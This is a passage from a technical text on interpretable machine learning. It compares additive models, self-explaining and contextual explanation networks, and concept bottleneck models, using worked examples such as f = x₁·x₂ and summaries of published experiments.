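Opaque models have also improved since 2025, especially at predicting numbers. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a TabArena rating for its pretrained network of 1,676 over all 51 datasets and 2,024 on the 13 with a numerical outcome, where six other methods rated higher. Thirteen datasets are not many, but the result suggests that a readable model may lose more accuracy when predicting a number than when predicting a class. The running example has the same pattern, since two rules match f's class exactly but even a tree with 64 leaves only approximates its output.

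These differences matter for regulation. Rudin considers banning opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the proposal as requiring the deployer to prove that no such model exists. Taken literally, that is nearly impossible, because failing with 16 readable methods does not rule out success with a seventeenth. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies only to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A company that reported 0.8430 against 0.8439 would find its opaque model hard to defend, while one whose best readable model made 30% more errors would have a good argument for keeping it.

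## Linear forms whose coefficients vary with the input

Rules and trees divide the inputs into regions, while another family of readable models adds up one term for each feature. The simplest is the linear model, θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ, whose coefficients θᵢ are fixed. Letting the coefficients vary with the input makes the model more flexible, but each added degree of flexibility makes it harder to interpret.

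| Model | What the coefficient of xᵢ depends on | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Nothing | Work out the effect of any change from one number per feature |
| Additive | xᵢ | Look up any prediction on one graph per feature |
| Additive with pairwise terms | xᵢ and one other feature at a time | Look up any prediction on graphs and heatmaps |
| Self-explaining network | The whole input | Read the terms of one prediction after the network has run |

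### Coefficients that depend on their own feature

In an additive model, each feature contributes the height of its own curve:

β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

For a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic function usually converts the sum to a probability. When xᵢ is not zero, its term fᵢ(xᵢ) equals xᵢ multiplied by the coefficient fᵢ(xᵢ)/xᵢ.

Explainable boosting machines build the curves from small trees, adding trees for one feature at a time, and may need millions of them. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) replaced the trees with one neural network per feature and got similar accuracy. Each network is as opaque inside as any other, but it has only one input, so a graph of its output shows everything it does. Agarwal and colleagues therefore call the graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction. A reader can see how the sum changes when an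 applicant's income rises from 30,000 to 40,000 by comparing two heights on the income graph, and the difference is the same for every applicant.

A graph can show exactly what a model computes and still misrepresent the world. Ordinary networks tend to learn smooth curves and miss sudden jumps, so Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit whose slope can become very steep. On hospital records used to predict deaths in intensive care, networks with these units produced more jagged graphs than ordinary ones, but both scored about 0.829 for accuracy. A doctor looking for a dangerous threshold could find different ones in the two sets of graphs and could not use the scores to choose between them. Agarwal and colleagues plot the curves from many trained copies of the model together, along with the amount of data at each point, so that readers can see where the curves differ.

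Adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another changes no prediction. To remove this ambiguity, Agarwal and colleagues subtract each curve's average over the training data from that curve and add these averages to the intercept β.

An additive model can learn nothing about the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂, if the features are independent and each averages zero. The best height for the x₁ curve at any value of x₁ is the average of f over all cases with that value, which is x₁ times the average of x₂, or zero. The same holds for the x₂ curve, so the model always predicts zero and its R² is zero.

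If the features average 2 and 3 instead, the best additive fit is 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, the tangent plane at (2, 3). A flat graph can therefore mean that a feature has no effect, or that its effects cancel out across the data.

### Terms for pairs of features

Adding a pairwise term f₁₂(x₁, x₂) solves the problem, because the term can be x₁·x₂ itself. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) shows such terms as heatmaps, alongside a line plot for each feature. The number of possible heatmaps grows quickly, since 30 features have 435 pairs. Pairwise terms also can't represent an effect that depends on three features at once.

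Pairwise terms also create a new ambiguity. Both of these expressions equal x₁·x₂:

5x₁ + (x₁·x₂ − 5x₁)

−5x₁ + (x₁·x₂ + 5x₁)

The line plot for x₁ rises steeply in the first version and falls steeply in the second, although both versions make the same predictions. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that the pairwise term keep only what single-feature curves cannot represent. Their algorithm does this exactly for models whose output is constant within each cell of a grid, including tree-based models. When they applied it to models trained on several datasets, many effects changed a great deal, and some of the new graphs contradicted the old ones.

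The purified version is unique only for a given distribution of cases. If the features are independent and average zero, both line plots for the running example are flat and the heatmap shows x₁·x₂. If they average 2 and 3, the same function becomes

6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3) + (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3)

Now both line plots slope upwards. Two hospitals that used the same model on different patients could get different sets of graphs, and both sets would be correct.

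### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, let every coefficient depend on the whole input. Their design has three parts:

1. A concept encoder, h(x), turns the input into a small number of concepts. For tables, the concepts can simply be the original features.
2. A second network, θ(x), computes a coefficient for each concept.
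3. An aggregation function combines the products of concepts and coefficients. In all the experiments it adds them up.

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

The explanation of a prediction is the list of concepts with their coefficients. If there are several classes, the network computes a separate set of coefficients for each.

For images, the network has to learn its own concepts. The encoder trains together with a decoder that learns to reconstruct the image from the concept values, so the concepts have to retain most of the image's information. A penalty keeps most concepts inactive for any one image. Because the concepts aren't named in advance, people interpret each one by looking at the training images that give it the highest values.

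In a linear model, each coefficient is also a slope: raising feature i by one changes the output by θᵢ. This is no longer true when θ varies, because changing the input changes the coefficients too. With the original features as concepts, the slopes of f are

∇f(x) = θ(x) + Σ xᵢ·∇θᵢ(x)

where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add a penalty during training equal to the size of the gap between ∇f(x) and θ(x), which is the last term in the formula. (With learned concepts, the penalty first multiplies θ by the slopes of the concepts, so that both sides describe changes in the input.) A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts against prediction error.

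### Different coefficients for the same prediction

Without the penalty, a self-explaining network can represent the running example in many ways, three of which are shown in the table. The last two columns show the result of using the coefficients from (2, 1) to predict a nearby case.

| θ(x) | Coefficients at (2, 1) | Prediction for (3, 1), where f = 3 | Prediction for (2, 2), where f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
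| (x₂, 0) | 1 and 0 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, x₁) | 0 and 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (x₂/2, x₁/2) | 0.5 and 1 | 2.5 | 3 |

All three networks output exactly x₁·x₂ for every input, so testing their predictions cannot distinguish them. But the first explanation attributes the whole output to x₁, the second attributes it to x₂, and the third splits it equally. In each case the explanation is part of the deployed model, but it is guaranteed to match the model's output only at the input for which the network computed the coefficients. At any other input, those coefficients are a local surrogate and can be wrong, as any local surrogate can.

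This freedom is not special to multiplication. Any function that is zero at the origin can take the form θ(x)·x, with

θ(x) = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Writing a model as a sum of coefficients times features therefore places almost no restriction on what it computes.

### What the gradient penalty gives up

The slopes of the running example are (x₂, x₁), and none of the three sets of coefficients equals them. No exact set could, because multiplying the slopes by the features and adding up gives x₂·x₁ + x₁·x₂, which is twice the output.

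If the penalty were zero everywhere, it would restrict the function itself. Suppose the concepts are the original features, there is no constant term, and θ(x) = ∇f(x) for every x. Then

f(x) = x·∇f(x)

Now multiply the whole input by a positive number t and see how the output changes with t:

d/dt f(tx) = x·∇f(tx) = f(tx)/t

The second step applies the first equation at the point tx. It follows that f(tx)/t does not change with t:

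d/dt [f(tx)/t] = (1/t)·f(tx)/t − f(tx)/t² = 0

At t = 1 the ratio is f(x), so f(tx) = t·f(x) for every positive t, and doubling all the features must double the output. In the running example, x₁·x₂, doubling both features quadruples the output, so a network can't represent this function exactly and also have zero penalty.

The function can still be nonlinear as the direction from the origin changes. For example, x₁·x₂/√(x₁² + x₂²) satisfies the condition everywhere except at the origin, where it must be separately defined as zero. It is positive exactly when x₁·x₂ is, so it classifies every case in the running example correctly, although its numerical values are wrong. However, along any straight line out from the origin, the output can only rise at a constant rate, fall at a constant rate or stay at zero. If dose were its only feature and always positive, such a model could not learn that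 a medicine works at medium doses but not at low or high ones.

If f is smooth at the origin, the condition forces it to be linear everywhere. As t approaches zero, f(tx)/t approaches a linear function of x, and since the ratio is the same for every t, f must equal that linear function. The penalty therefore takes away the flexibility that varying coefficients were supposed to provide.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also obtains this kind of function, but by removing the constant terms from every layer of an ordinary network. Many networks then satisfy f(tx) = t·f(x). The slopes of such a network, multiplied by the features, add up to its output, so it needs no second network to compute coefficients.

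In practice, λ is finite and the penalty is small rather than zero. If the network keeps the output of the running example exact, the penalty still favours a single explanation. At (2, 1), this is (0.2, 1.6), which is closer to the slopes (1, 2) than any other pair of coefficients that gives the right output, but not equal to them.

A small penalty also doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. Subhash and colleagues list the gap between θ and the gradient as a measure of how far the coefficients are from constant. But the function √(x₁² + x₂²) has no such gap away from the origin, and its coefficients still change from (1, 0) at (0.01, 0) to (0, 1) at (0, 0.01).

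### The 2018 experiments

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first checked that the design predicted well. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at λ = 1, the strongest setting they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy was 78.56%, which they considered normal for a model of that size. An ordinary network in an earlier paper, *Contextual Explanation Networks*, had reached 90.6%.

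On the COMPAS data, the self-explaining network scored 82.02% and logistic regression 78.54%. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe the labels as the risk scores that COMPAS itself produced. If so, the percentages measure fidelity to COMPAS, not accuracy in predicting arrests. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also removed cases whose label differed from that of at least 80% of otherwise identical cases, which makes the task easier for both models.

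To measure stability, they searched around each input for the nearby point that maximised

(change in the explanation) / (change in the concepts)

A lower maximum means a more stable explanation. Self-explaining networks were consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and several gradient-based methods. The search was less thorough for the other methods, with 40 trials for LIME and 200 for the rest, but this would have made them look more stable, because a weaker search finds less instability. In one example, noise that changed a network's predicted probability for a digit by at most 0.0001 visibly changed the other methods' explanations.

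Increasing the penalty weight λ made explanations more stable, and moderate values often also improved accuracy. But a linear model gets a perfect stability score however badly it predicts, because its coefficients are the same for every input.

The faithfulness test compared the coefficients with the effect of removing features. For a self-explaining network, removing a feature means setting its coefficient to zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels, because the model's design defines what removal means. But the result is nearly automatic, because the model adds up its terms and deleting one lowers the sum by exactly that term. All three explanations of the running example would pass if the test scored each feature by its term, although they disagree about which feature matters.

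Four graduate students later tried to reproduce the work and reported the results in a blog post, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They found what seemed to be a major bug in a publicly available implementation, so they wrote their own. They got similar accuracy on MNIST and COMPAS, but increasing the penalty reduced accuracy much more than the 2018 paper had reported. They also had trouble finding explanations that made sense, and the ones they found were not typical.

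The students also point out that a coefficient can't be interpreted without its concept's value, because a positive coefficient lowers the output when the value is negative.

### Whether the opacity has moved into θ

A self-explaining network replaces an opaque f with a readable sum, but another opaque network computes its coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that without further constraints the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network, a point also made in *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020). They argue that the coefficients regain a local meaning if they change slowly with the input and apply to concepts that people can recognise.

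Slowly changing coefficients do help, because a reader can use one set of coefficients for every case in a region where θ is nearly constant. But θ can be nearly constant only where f is itself nearly linear. In the running example, each slope changes by one whenever the other feature changes by one, so coefficients that stayed the same over a wide region would be wrong for most of it.

The concepts are less robust. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, made small changes to MNIST images that altered the concept values but not the predicted digit. They could give a 9 concept values close to those of a 2 while hardly changing the coefficients. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of a different digit than unaltered images of the same digit were to one another.

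The 2018 stability measure can't detect this because it divides by the change in the concepts, so a larger jump in the concept values gives a better score. Zheng and colleagues showed the same problem in a second model, which classifies an image by its distance from stored examples. Its coefficients are fixed, so its stability score is perfect, but they altered an image of a 2 so that the nearest stored example was a 0, and the model still labelled it a 2. Such deliberate attacks are a worst case and are little evidence of how often ordinary noise would do the same.

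The students who reproduced the 2018 work also thought the concepts were the main problem. The images that give a concept its highest value show only one end of its range, and one concept can mix several properties, such as thickness and roundness. The students replaced the encoder with one that encourages concepts to vary independently, and showed each concept as a row of images in which only that concept's value changed. This made the concepts easier to interpret, but they still overlapped.

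### Contextual explanation networks

A related design avoids some of the ambiguity by splitting the input in two. In Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing's *Contextual Explanation Networks* (2017), a network reads one part, the context c, and generates the coefficients of a linear model. The linear model then applies them to the other part, the attributes x:

f(c, x) = θ(c)·x

Al-Shedivat and colleagues describe this as a generalisation of Hastie and Tibshirani's 1993 varying-coefficient models, in which coefficients are smooth functions of other variables.

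In the running example, let x₂ be the context and x₁ the attribute. The only coefficient that gives the right output for every x₁ is x₂, which is also the true slope. A reader can change x₁ and work out the new output, because the coefficient stays the same. This requires that the attributes can change while the context does not, so it fails if the attributes come from the context. That was the case in Al-Shedivat and colleagues' test on film reviews, where the context was the text and the attributes were its topics.

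Their clearest example predicts which groups of households in Uganda are poor. The context is a set of satellite images, and the attributes are 65 survey variables, such as the reliability of the water supply. The network can only mix 16 linear models that it learns for the whole dataset, which keeps the coefficients readable. In practice it nearly always picked one of two, the first mostly for urban areas and the second for rural ones. A reader can study both models in advance, so the only opaque step is how the network chooses between them.

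The network predicted 81.5% of the 142 test cases correctly, compared with 75.7% for logistic regression on the survey variables and 77.9% for a similar model that mixes predictions instead of coefficients. These leads amount to only about eight and five cases, respectively, so they are weak evidence that the network is more accurate.

The design can fail if the context alone is enough to predict the outcome. The network can then generate one set of coefficients for poor households and another for the rest, regardless of the survey answers. The predictions would be accurate, but the coefficients would only encode a prediction the network had already computed from the context.

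Al-Shedivat and colleagues discourage this by rewarding the network when the outcome remains uncertain to someone who sees only the coefficients. They measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for two equally likely classes. In the poverty test, the entropy was about 0.77 bits for one linear model and 0.72 for the other, so knowing which model the network had chosen left most of the uncertainty.

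They also proved a lower bound on how much the attributes contribute to accuracy:

(δ − 1)/log₂(number of classes) − ε

where δ is the minimum entropy in bits and ε is the error rate. With two classes, δ can't exceed 1, so the bound is never above zero and guarantees nothing. It can be useful with ten classes, where δ can be as high as 3.3. For the poverty model, the measured entropies are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

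Predicting through the attributes can also help a developer notice when they hold little information. Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise to the attributes and then used LIME to explain an ordinary network that had seen only the clean context. LIME still matched the network's decisions almost perfectly, even when the attributes were close to pure noise. The contextual network, which predicts through the attributes, became less accurate as the noise increased.

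### Intercepts that absorb the prediction

*Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023) revived the idea for tables, using a deep network to generate the weights of a linear model for each case. The intercept, w₀(x), also varies with the input, which removes the restriction that the gradient penalty imposes. For example, coefficients (x₂, x₁) and an intercept of −x₁·x₂ give an output of exactly x₁·x₂, and every coefficient is the true slope. At (2, 1), the explanation is x₁ + 2x₂ − 2, which is the tangent plane.

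But the network could also put the whole prediction into the intercept and set every coefficient to zero. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*. They trained networks on data from 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ plus a little noise, and compared the weights for one test case with the true tangent plane.

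| | True value | Original training | With a local fidelity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.968 | 0.593 | 0.968 |
| Coefficient of x₁ | 0.667 | −0.005 | 0.656 |
| Coefficient of x₂ | 0.905 | 0.009 | 0.913 |
| Mean squared error on all test cases | 0.0100 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The two networks predict almost equally well, but according to the first one's explanation neither feature matters. Hammer and colleagues attribute this to the original training method's penalty on the total size of the weights, which is meant to keep explanations short. For a given output, the penalty is smallest when all the weight is on the feature with the largest value. The intercept acts as a feature whose value is always 1. In this test case the features were −0.095 and −0.333, so the penalty was smallest when the intercept produced the whole prediction, about 0.59.

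The problem also depends on the network that generates the weights. With a different network, the original method gave coefficients of 0.488 and 0.702, which are too small but not meaningless.

Hammer and colleagues' fidelity penalty creates new points between a case and similar cases in the data. It then compares the network's full prediction at each point with the prediction from the original case's weights. This is the test in the last two columns of the three-way comparison above, applied during training. The fidelity penalty takes less compute than the gradient penalty and is less sensitive to small fluctuations in the function.

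On artificial data with sudden jumps, the penalty cut the error in the local slopes from 3.95 to 0.13. LIME's error was 3.20 when it explained an ordinary network. The penalty trains the network to reduce almost the same error, so a large improvement is unsurprising. No method was consistently best at ranking the features. On seven real datasets, the penalised network's average AUROC was 0.818, slightly below logistic regression's 0.820, so the varying coefficients gave no overall gain in accuracy there.

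*CoxSE* (2024) adapts self-explaining networks to predict survival times. It matched an opaque network's performance, and its explanations were more stable than SHAP's explanations of that network. A second version, in which each coefficient depends only on its own feature, couldn't represent interactions between features.

The most accurate recent design doesn't use a network to generate the coefficients directly. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, start from TabICLv2, a version of the pretrained network TabICL. Their method, TICL³, has three steps:

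1. It fits one linear model to the pretrained network's predictions for the whole training set.
2. For each new case, it finds the 400 training cases that the pretrained network represents most similarly, and fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on them.
3. It adds the two models together and uses the result to make the prediction.

This is close to deploying a local surrogate in place of the model it imitates. Across 386 tests, TICL³ was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. Each local model covers 400 training cases, which is at least a quarter of the training set because the tests used at most 1,600.

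On artificial data where the relevant features were known, TICL³'s coefficients identified them less well than LIME's explanations of TabICLv2 did. The average scores were 0.54 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The two explanations describe different models, so the lower score doesn't mean that TICL³'s coefficients are an inaccurate description of the sum it computes.

A faster version of TICL³ blends linear models fitted in advance. It was almost as accurate as the original, but every coefficient was zero for 43.8% of the real cases tested. Its predictions for those cases varied only through the intercept and the choice of models to blend. Eisenberg and colleagues therefore don't treat this version as equally good for explaining predictions.

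They also warn that even in the main version, a zero coefficient doesn't mean the prediction is independent of the feature, because the feature may still affect which training cases the method selects and, through them, all the other coefficients.

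## Predicting through named concepts

Self-explaining networks learn concepts that people have to interpret afterwards. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) fixes the names in advance, and computes its output only from the predicted values of concepts such as "black wings":

ĉ = g(x), f(x) = h(ĉ)

Here g, usually a deep network, turns the image x into concept values ĉ, and h, often a linear model, turns those values into a prediction.

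The idea dates from 2009, when Kumar and colleagues used named attributes to recognise faces and Lampert and colleagues used them to identify animals. One attraction was that a classifier could recognise an animal from a list of its attributes, without any training photographs of it. Ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate than these models. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design by showing that almost any neural network can become a CBM if one of its layers has exactly one unit per concept. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs, about half of them from 2025.

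### Three ways to train

Each training image needs true concept values c as well as a true outcome y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to use them:

- Independent training fits g to predict c from x, and separately fits h to predict y from the true c. Only when the model is in use does h receive predicted values.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits h to g's predictions, so h can adapt to g's errors.
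- Joint training fits both at once, by minimising this sum over the training cases:

L_Y( h(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(x), cⱼ )

L_Y penalises wrong outputs and L_C penalises wrong concept values. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match the concepts.

CBMs also differ in what they pass to h. A hard CBM passes only 0 or 1 for each concept, while a soft CBM passes a probability. Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird classifiers used logits, the raw scores that a logistic function turns into probabilities.

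In the running example, suppose the concepts are "x₁ is positive" and "x₂ is positive". With hard values, h can be a table of four rows that gives the right class whenever neither input is zero. A linear h would fail, because this is the exclusive-or pattern again. Whichever h is used, the size of the product is lost. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, the best prediction of the product from these concepts has an R² of 0.56, the same as the tree with four leaves. A soft CBM could do better if its probability for "x₁ is positive" rose steadily with x₁, but only because the probability would then also carry information about the size of x₁, which is not part of the named concept.

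### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists also grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The standard network in the table was trained without concept labels. Its concept errors come from a probe, a linear model that predicts each concept from the network's internal activations.

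| Training | Knees: error in grade | Knees: error in concepts | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(The knee figures are root-mean-square errors.)

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Joint training did best on the birds, with λ at only 0.01. A concept error of 3.4% means about four wrong concepts per photograph.

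On the X-rays, a sequential CBM trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues explain how this can happen in a simple setting, where the k concepts are noisy linear functions of d input features and the outcome is a noisy linear function of the concepts. With enough training cases, the independent CBM's avoidable error, divided by the standard model's, is at most

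( (k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C² ) / ( σ_Y² + σ_C² )

where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the noise variances of the outcome and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 features and an outcome ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.1. The result assumes that the concepts contain everything in the input that bears on the outcome, which is rarely true of a list that people have drawn up.

Koh and colleagues also trained the models on bird photographs in which each species always appeared against its own kind of scene, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds and the joint CBM 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the training photographs showed that concept against many backgrounds, which made the background less useful for predicting it. A different set of concepts might not have reduced the error.

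Two details limit how much these experiments show about readable models. In the knee model, h was a small three-layer neural network, so a reader could see the ten concept grades but not how the model combined them. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues assigned concepts to each species rather than to each photograph. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings.

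### Correcting a concept

Because the output depends only on the concept values, a person can replace a wrong value and recompute the output, which is called an intervention. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak, which a model might label a crow if its size is medium and a raven if it is large. Suppose the photograph shows a raven, but g has predicted the wrong size. In this example, h is linear and its weights are invented.

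| Concept | Predicted value | Corrected value | Weight for crow | Weight for raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Black beak | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium size | 0.8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Large size | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the predicted values, crow scores 1.8 + 1.8 + 2.4 = 6.0 and raven scores 1.8 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 4.2, so the label is crow. A birdwatcher then says the bird is large. This answer determines both size concepts, which is why Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts as a group. With both corrected, crow scores 3.6 and raven 6.6, so the label changes to raven. If these were the only two species, the probability of raven would rise from 0.14 to 0.95.

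The correction changes one prediction and leaves g as it was, so a similar photograph may produce the same mistake. The correction also does not show what causes the outcome. A model could use swelling to predict arthritis, and correcting a wrong swelling value could improve the prediction, even if reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

When h takes logits, no particular number means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They suspect this arbitrary choice partly explains why corrections helped their sequential and joint bird models less than the independent one. A joint model that passed probabilities to h responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passed logits.

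On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, since its h had trained on true values. But a joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the true values, because its concept layer had drifted too far from what the names meant. So a low error before correction doesn't guarantee that corrections will help.

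The corrections in these experiments came from the datasets rather than from practitioners. For birds, this makes the model's results look better than they would in practice. A real birdwatcher would answer from the photograph and sometimes be wrong, while the simulated one gave the value recorded for the species, which is also a clue to the label.

### Concepts that depend on each other

In a standard CBM, correcting one concept leaves all the others unchanged. But birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, so confirming a black crown should make a black throat more likely. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, models this dependence by assuming that each image belongs to one of several unnamed types, called latent classes, and that the concepts are independent within each type.

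Suppose a bird is equally likely to be of an all-black type or a mixed type. In the all-black type, 90% have a black crown and 90% a black throat. In the mixed type, both figures are 10%. The probability of a black throat starts at 0.5. If a person confirms the black crown, Bayes' rule raises the weight on the all-black type to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

and the probability of a black throat to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The real model does the same with up to 200 types, and a network computes the starting probabilities from the image. One of the types it learned contains blackbirds, a crow and a cuckoo-like bird called an ani, which belong to three different families but are all uniformly black.

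Park compared the model with a hard CBM and with the earlier stochastic CBM, which represents dependence between concepts with a Gaussian distribution over their logits. At each step, the simulated user corrected the concept whose probability was closest to 0.5.

| Model | Bird species right, no corrections | After five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| Stochastic CBM | 69.9% | 87.5% |
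| Latent class CBM | 72.4% | 96.9% |

The starting accuracies are lower than Koh and colleagues' because Park used a smaller image network. The improvement from five corrections is large, but Park prepared the bird data in the same way as Koh and colleagues, so each answer again describes the species. The choice of concepts to correct also matters. In a separate test, five corrections brought the stochastic CBM to 87.9% when it selected the most uncertain concepts, but only to 76.1% when concepts were selected at random.

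Park also simulated users who gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. When the latent class model was given this error rate, it could discount answers that did not fit the others, and its accuracy averaged 93.7% over the whole sequence of corrections. When it treated every answer as true, the average was 82.3%, slightly below the hard CBM's 83.0%. The model's advantage with unreliable users therefore depends on a good estimate of their error rate.

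### Concept embeddings

A short list of concepts may not contain enough information for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six yes-or-no concepts to sort photographs of faces into 256 classes. Six such values have only 64 combinations, so a hard CBM could output at most 64 of the classes.

Their concept embedding model gives each concept a vector of numbers instead of a single value. From the image, the network computes one vector for the concept being present (c⁺), another for it being absent (c⁻), and a probability p that it is present. The function h receives the mixture

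p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻

To correct a concept, a person sets p to 1 or 0, and h then receives one of the two vectors unmixed.

This recovers accuracy when the concepts are incomplete. But the explanation shows only the probabilities, while h also uses everything else in the vectors, and both vectors depend on the whole image. So two photographs can get different labels even after every concept is corrected to the same values, which is impossible in a hard CBM.

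Reports conflict on how well corrections work in this design. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that they helped more than in standard CBMs. Their training method randomly sets some of the probabilities to their true values, so that h learns to use corrected concepts. Park trained concept embedding models without this step. On the bird data, their accuracy was 69.6% before corrections, slightly higher than the hard CBM's, but averaged 87.5% over the sequence of corrections, compared with 96.0% for the hard CBM. Adding latent classes raised that average to 99.3%. The random corrections in training may explain the conflict, but Park's test cannot confirm this because it did not include them.

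### Post-hoc bottlenecks and residual paths

All of these models need concept labels for their training images. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) instead start with a trained network and change only its final step. To learn a concept such as stripes, they take 50 pairs of images with and without stripes, which can come from another dataset. They train a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two groups, and use the vector v perpendicular to its boundary to represent the concept. For a new image with activations z, the concept's value is z·v/‖v‖². A sparse linear model h, trained on true outcomes, then predicts the outcome from the concept values.

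This greatly reduces labelling. On the bird data, a standard CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to do equally well. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and AUROC for the two skin-lesion datasets.

| Data | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts plus residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
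| Birds | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 skin lesions | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With eight concepts, the model nearly matched the original network on HAM10000, but its AUROC on ISIC was 0.085 lower. Yuksekgonul and colleagues nevertheless write that eight concepts were enough to match it on both skin datasets.

In the "concepts only" version, the whole prediction formally passes through the concepts, but this may mean little if there are many of them. If V is the matrix of stacked concept vectors and W holds the weights of h, the output is W(Vz) = (WV)z, a linear function of the activations z. With as many independent concept vectors as activations, a suitable W can make WV equal to any linear classifier, whatever names the concepts have. Eight concepts are far too few for this, but many later models have hundreds or thousands. Tapli, Bouniot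 and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that a "linearity problem" lets recent CBMs bypass the bottleneck entirely.

The last column of the table adds an open bypass. After fitting h, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fix it and train a second linear model r on the activations to correct its errors, so the output becomes h(ĉ) + r(z). This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but on CIFAR-100, 16 points of accuracy come from a path with no named concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a version that feeds the concepts and the activations into one classifier, with a similar drawback.

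A residual path also weakens corrections. Suppose r adds 4 points to the crow's score in the earlier example. After the birdwatcher's correction, crow has 3.6 + 4 = 7.6 and raven still has 6.6, so the label stays wrong. The residual may also be responding to the bird's apparent size, and nobody can correct the size within the residual. Koh and colleagues warned about this in 2020. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual changed only wrong predictions, but accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

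Marcinkevičs, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, do without a bottleneck altogether. They train a probe q to predict concepts from a network's activations z. When a user supplies concept values c′, they search for new activations z′ that minimise

λ·L_C( q(z′), c′ ) + d(z, z′)

The first term makes the probe's output agree with the user, and the second keeps z′ close to the original activations. The rest of the network computes a new output from z′. The measure of success is the average drop in prediction loss after a correction. In the crow and raven example, the loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer) falls from 1.95 to 0.05.

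Chest X-ray classifiers fine-tuned to increase this gain responded to corrections as well as CBMs did, and predicted better. But the concepts affect their output only when someone makes a correction, so they don't explain predictions made without one.

### Concepts from a language model

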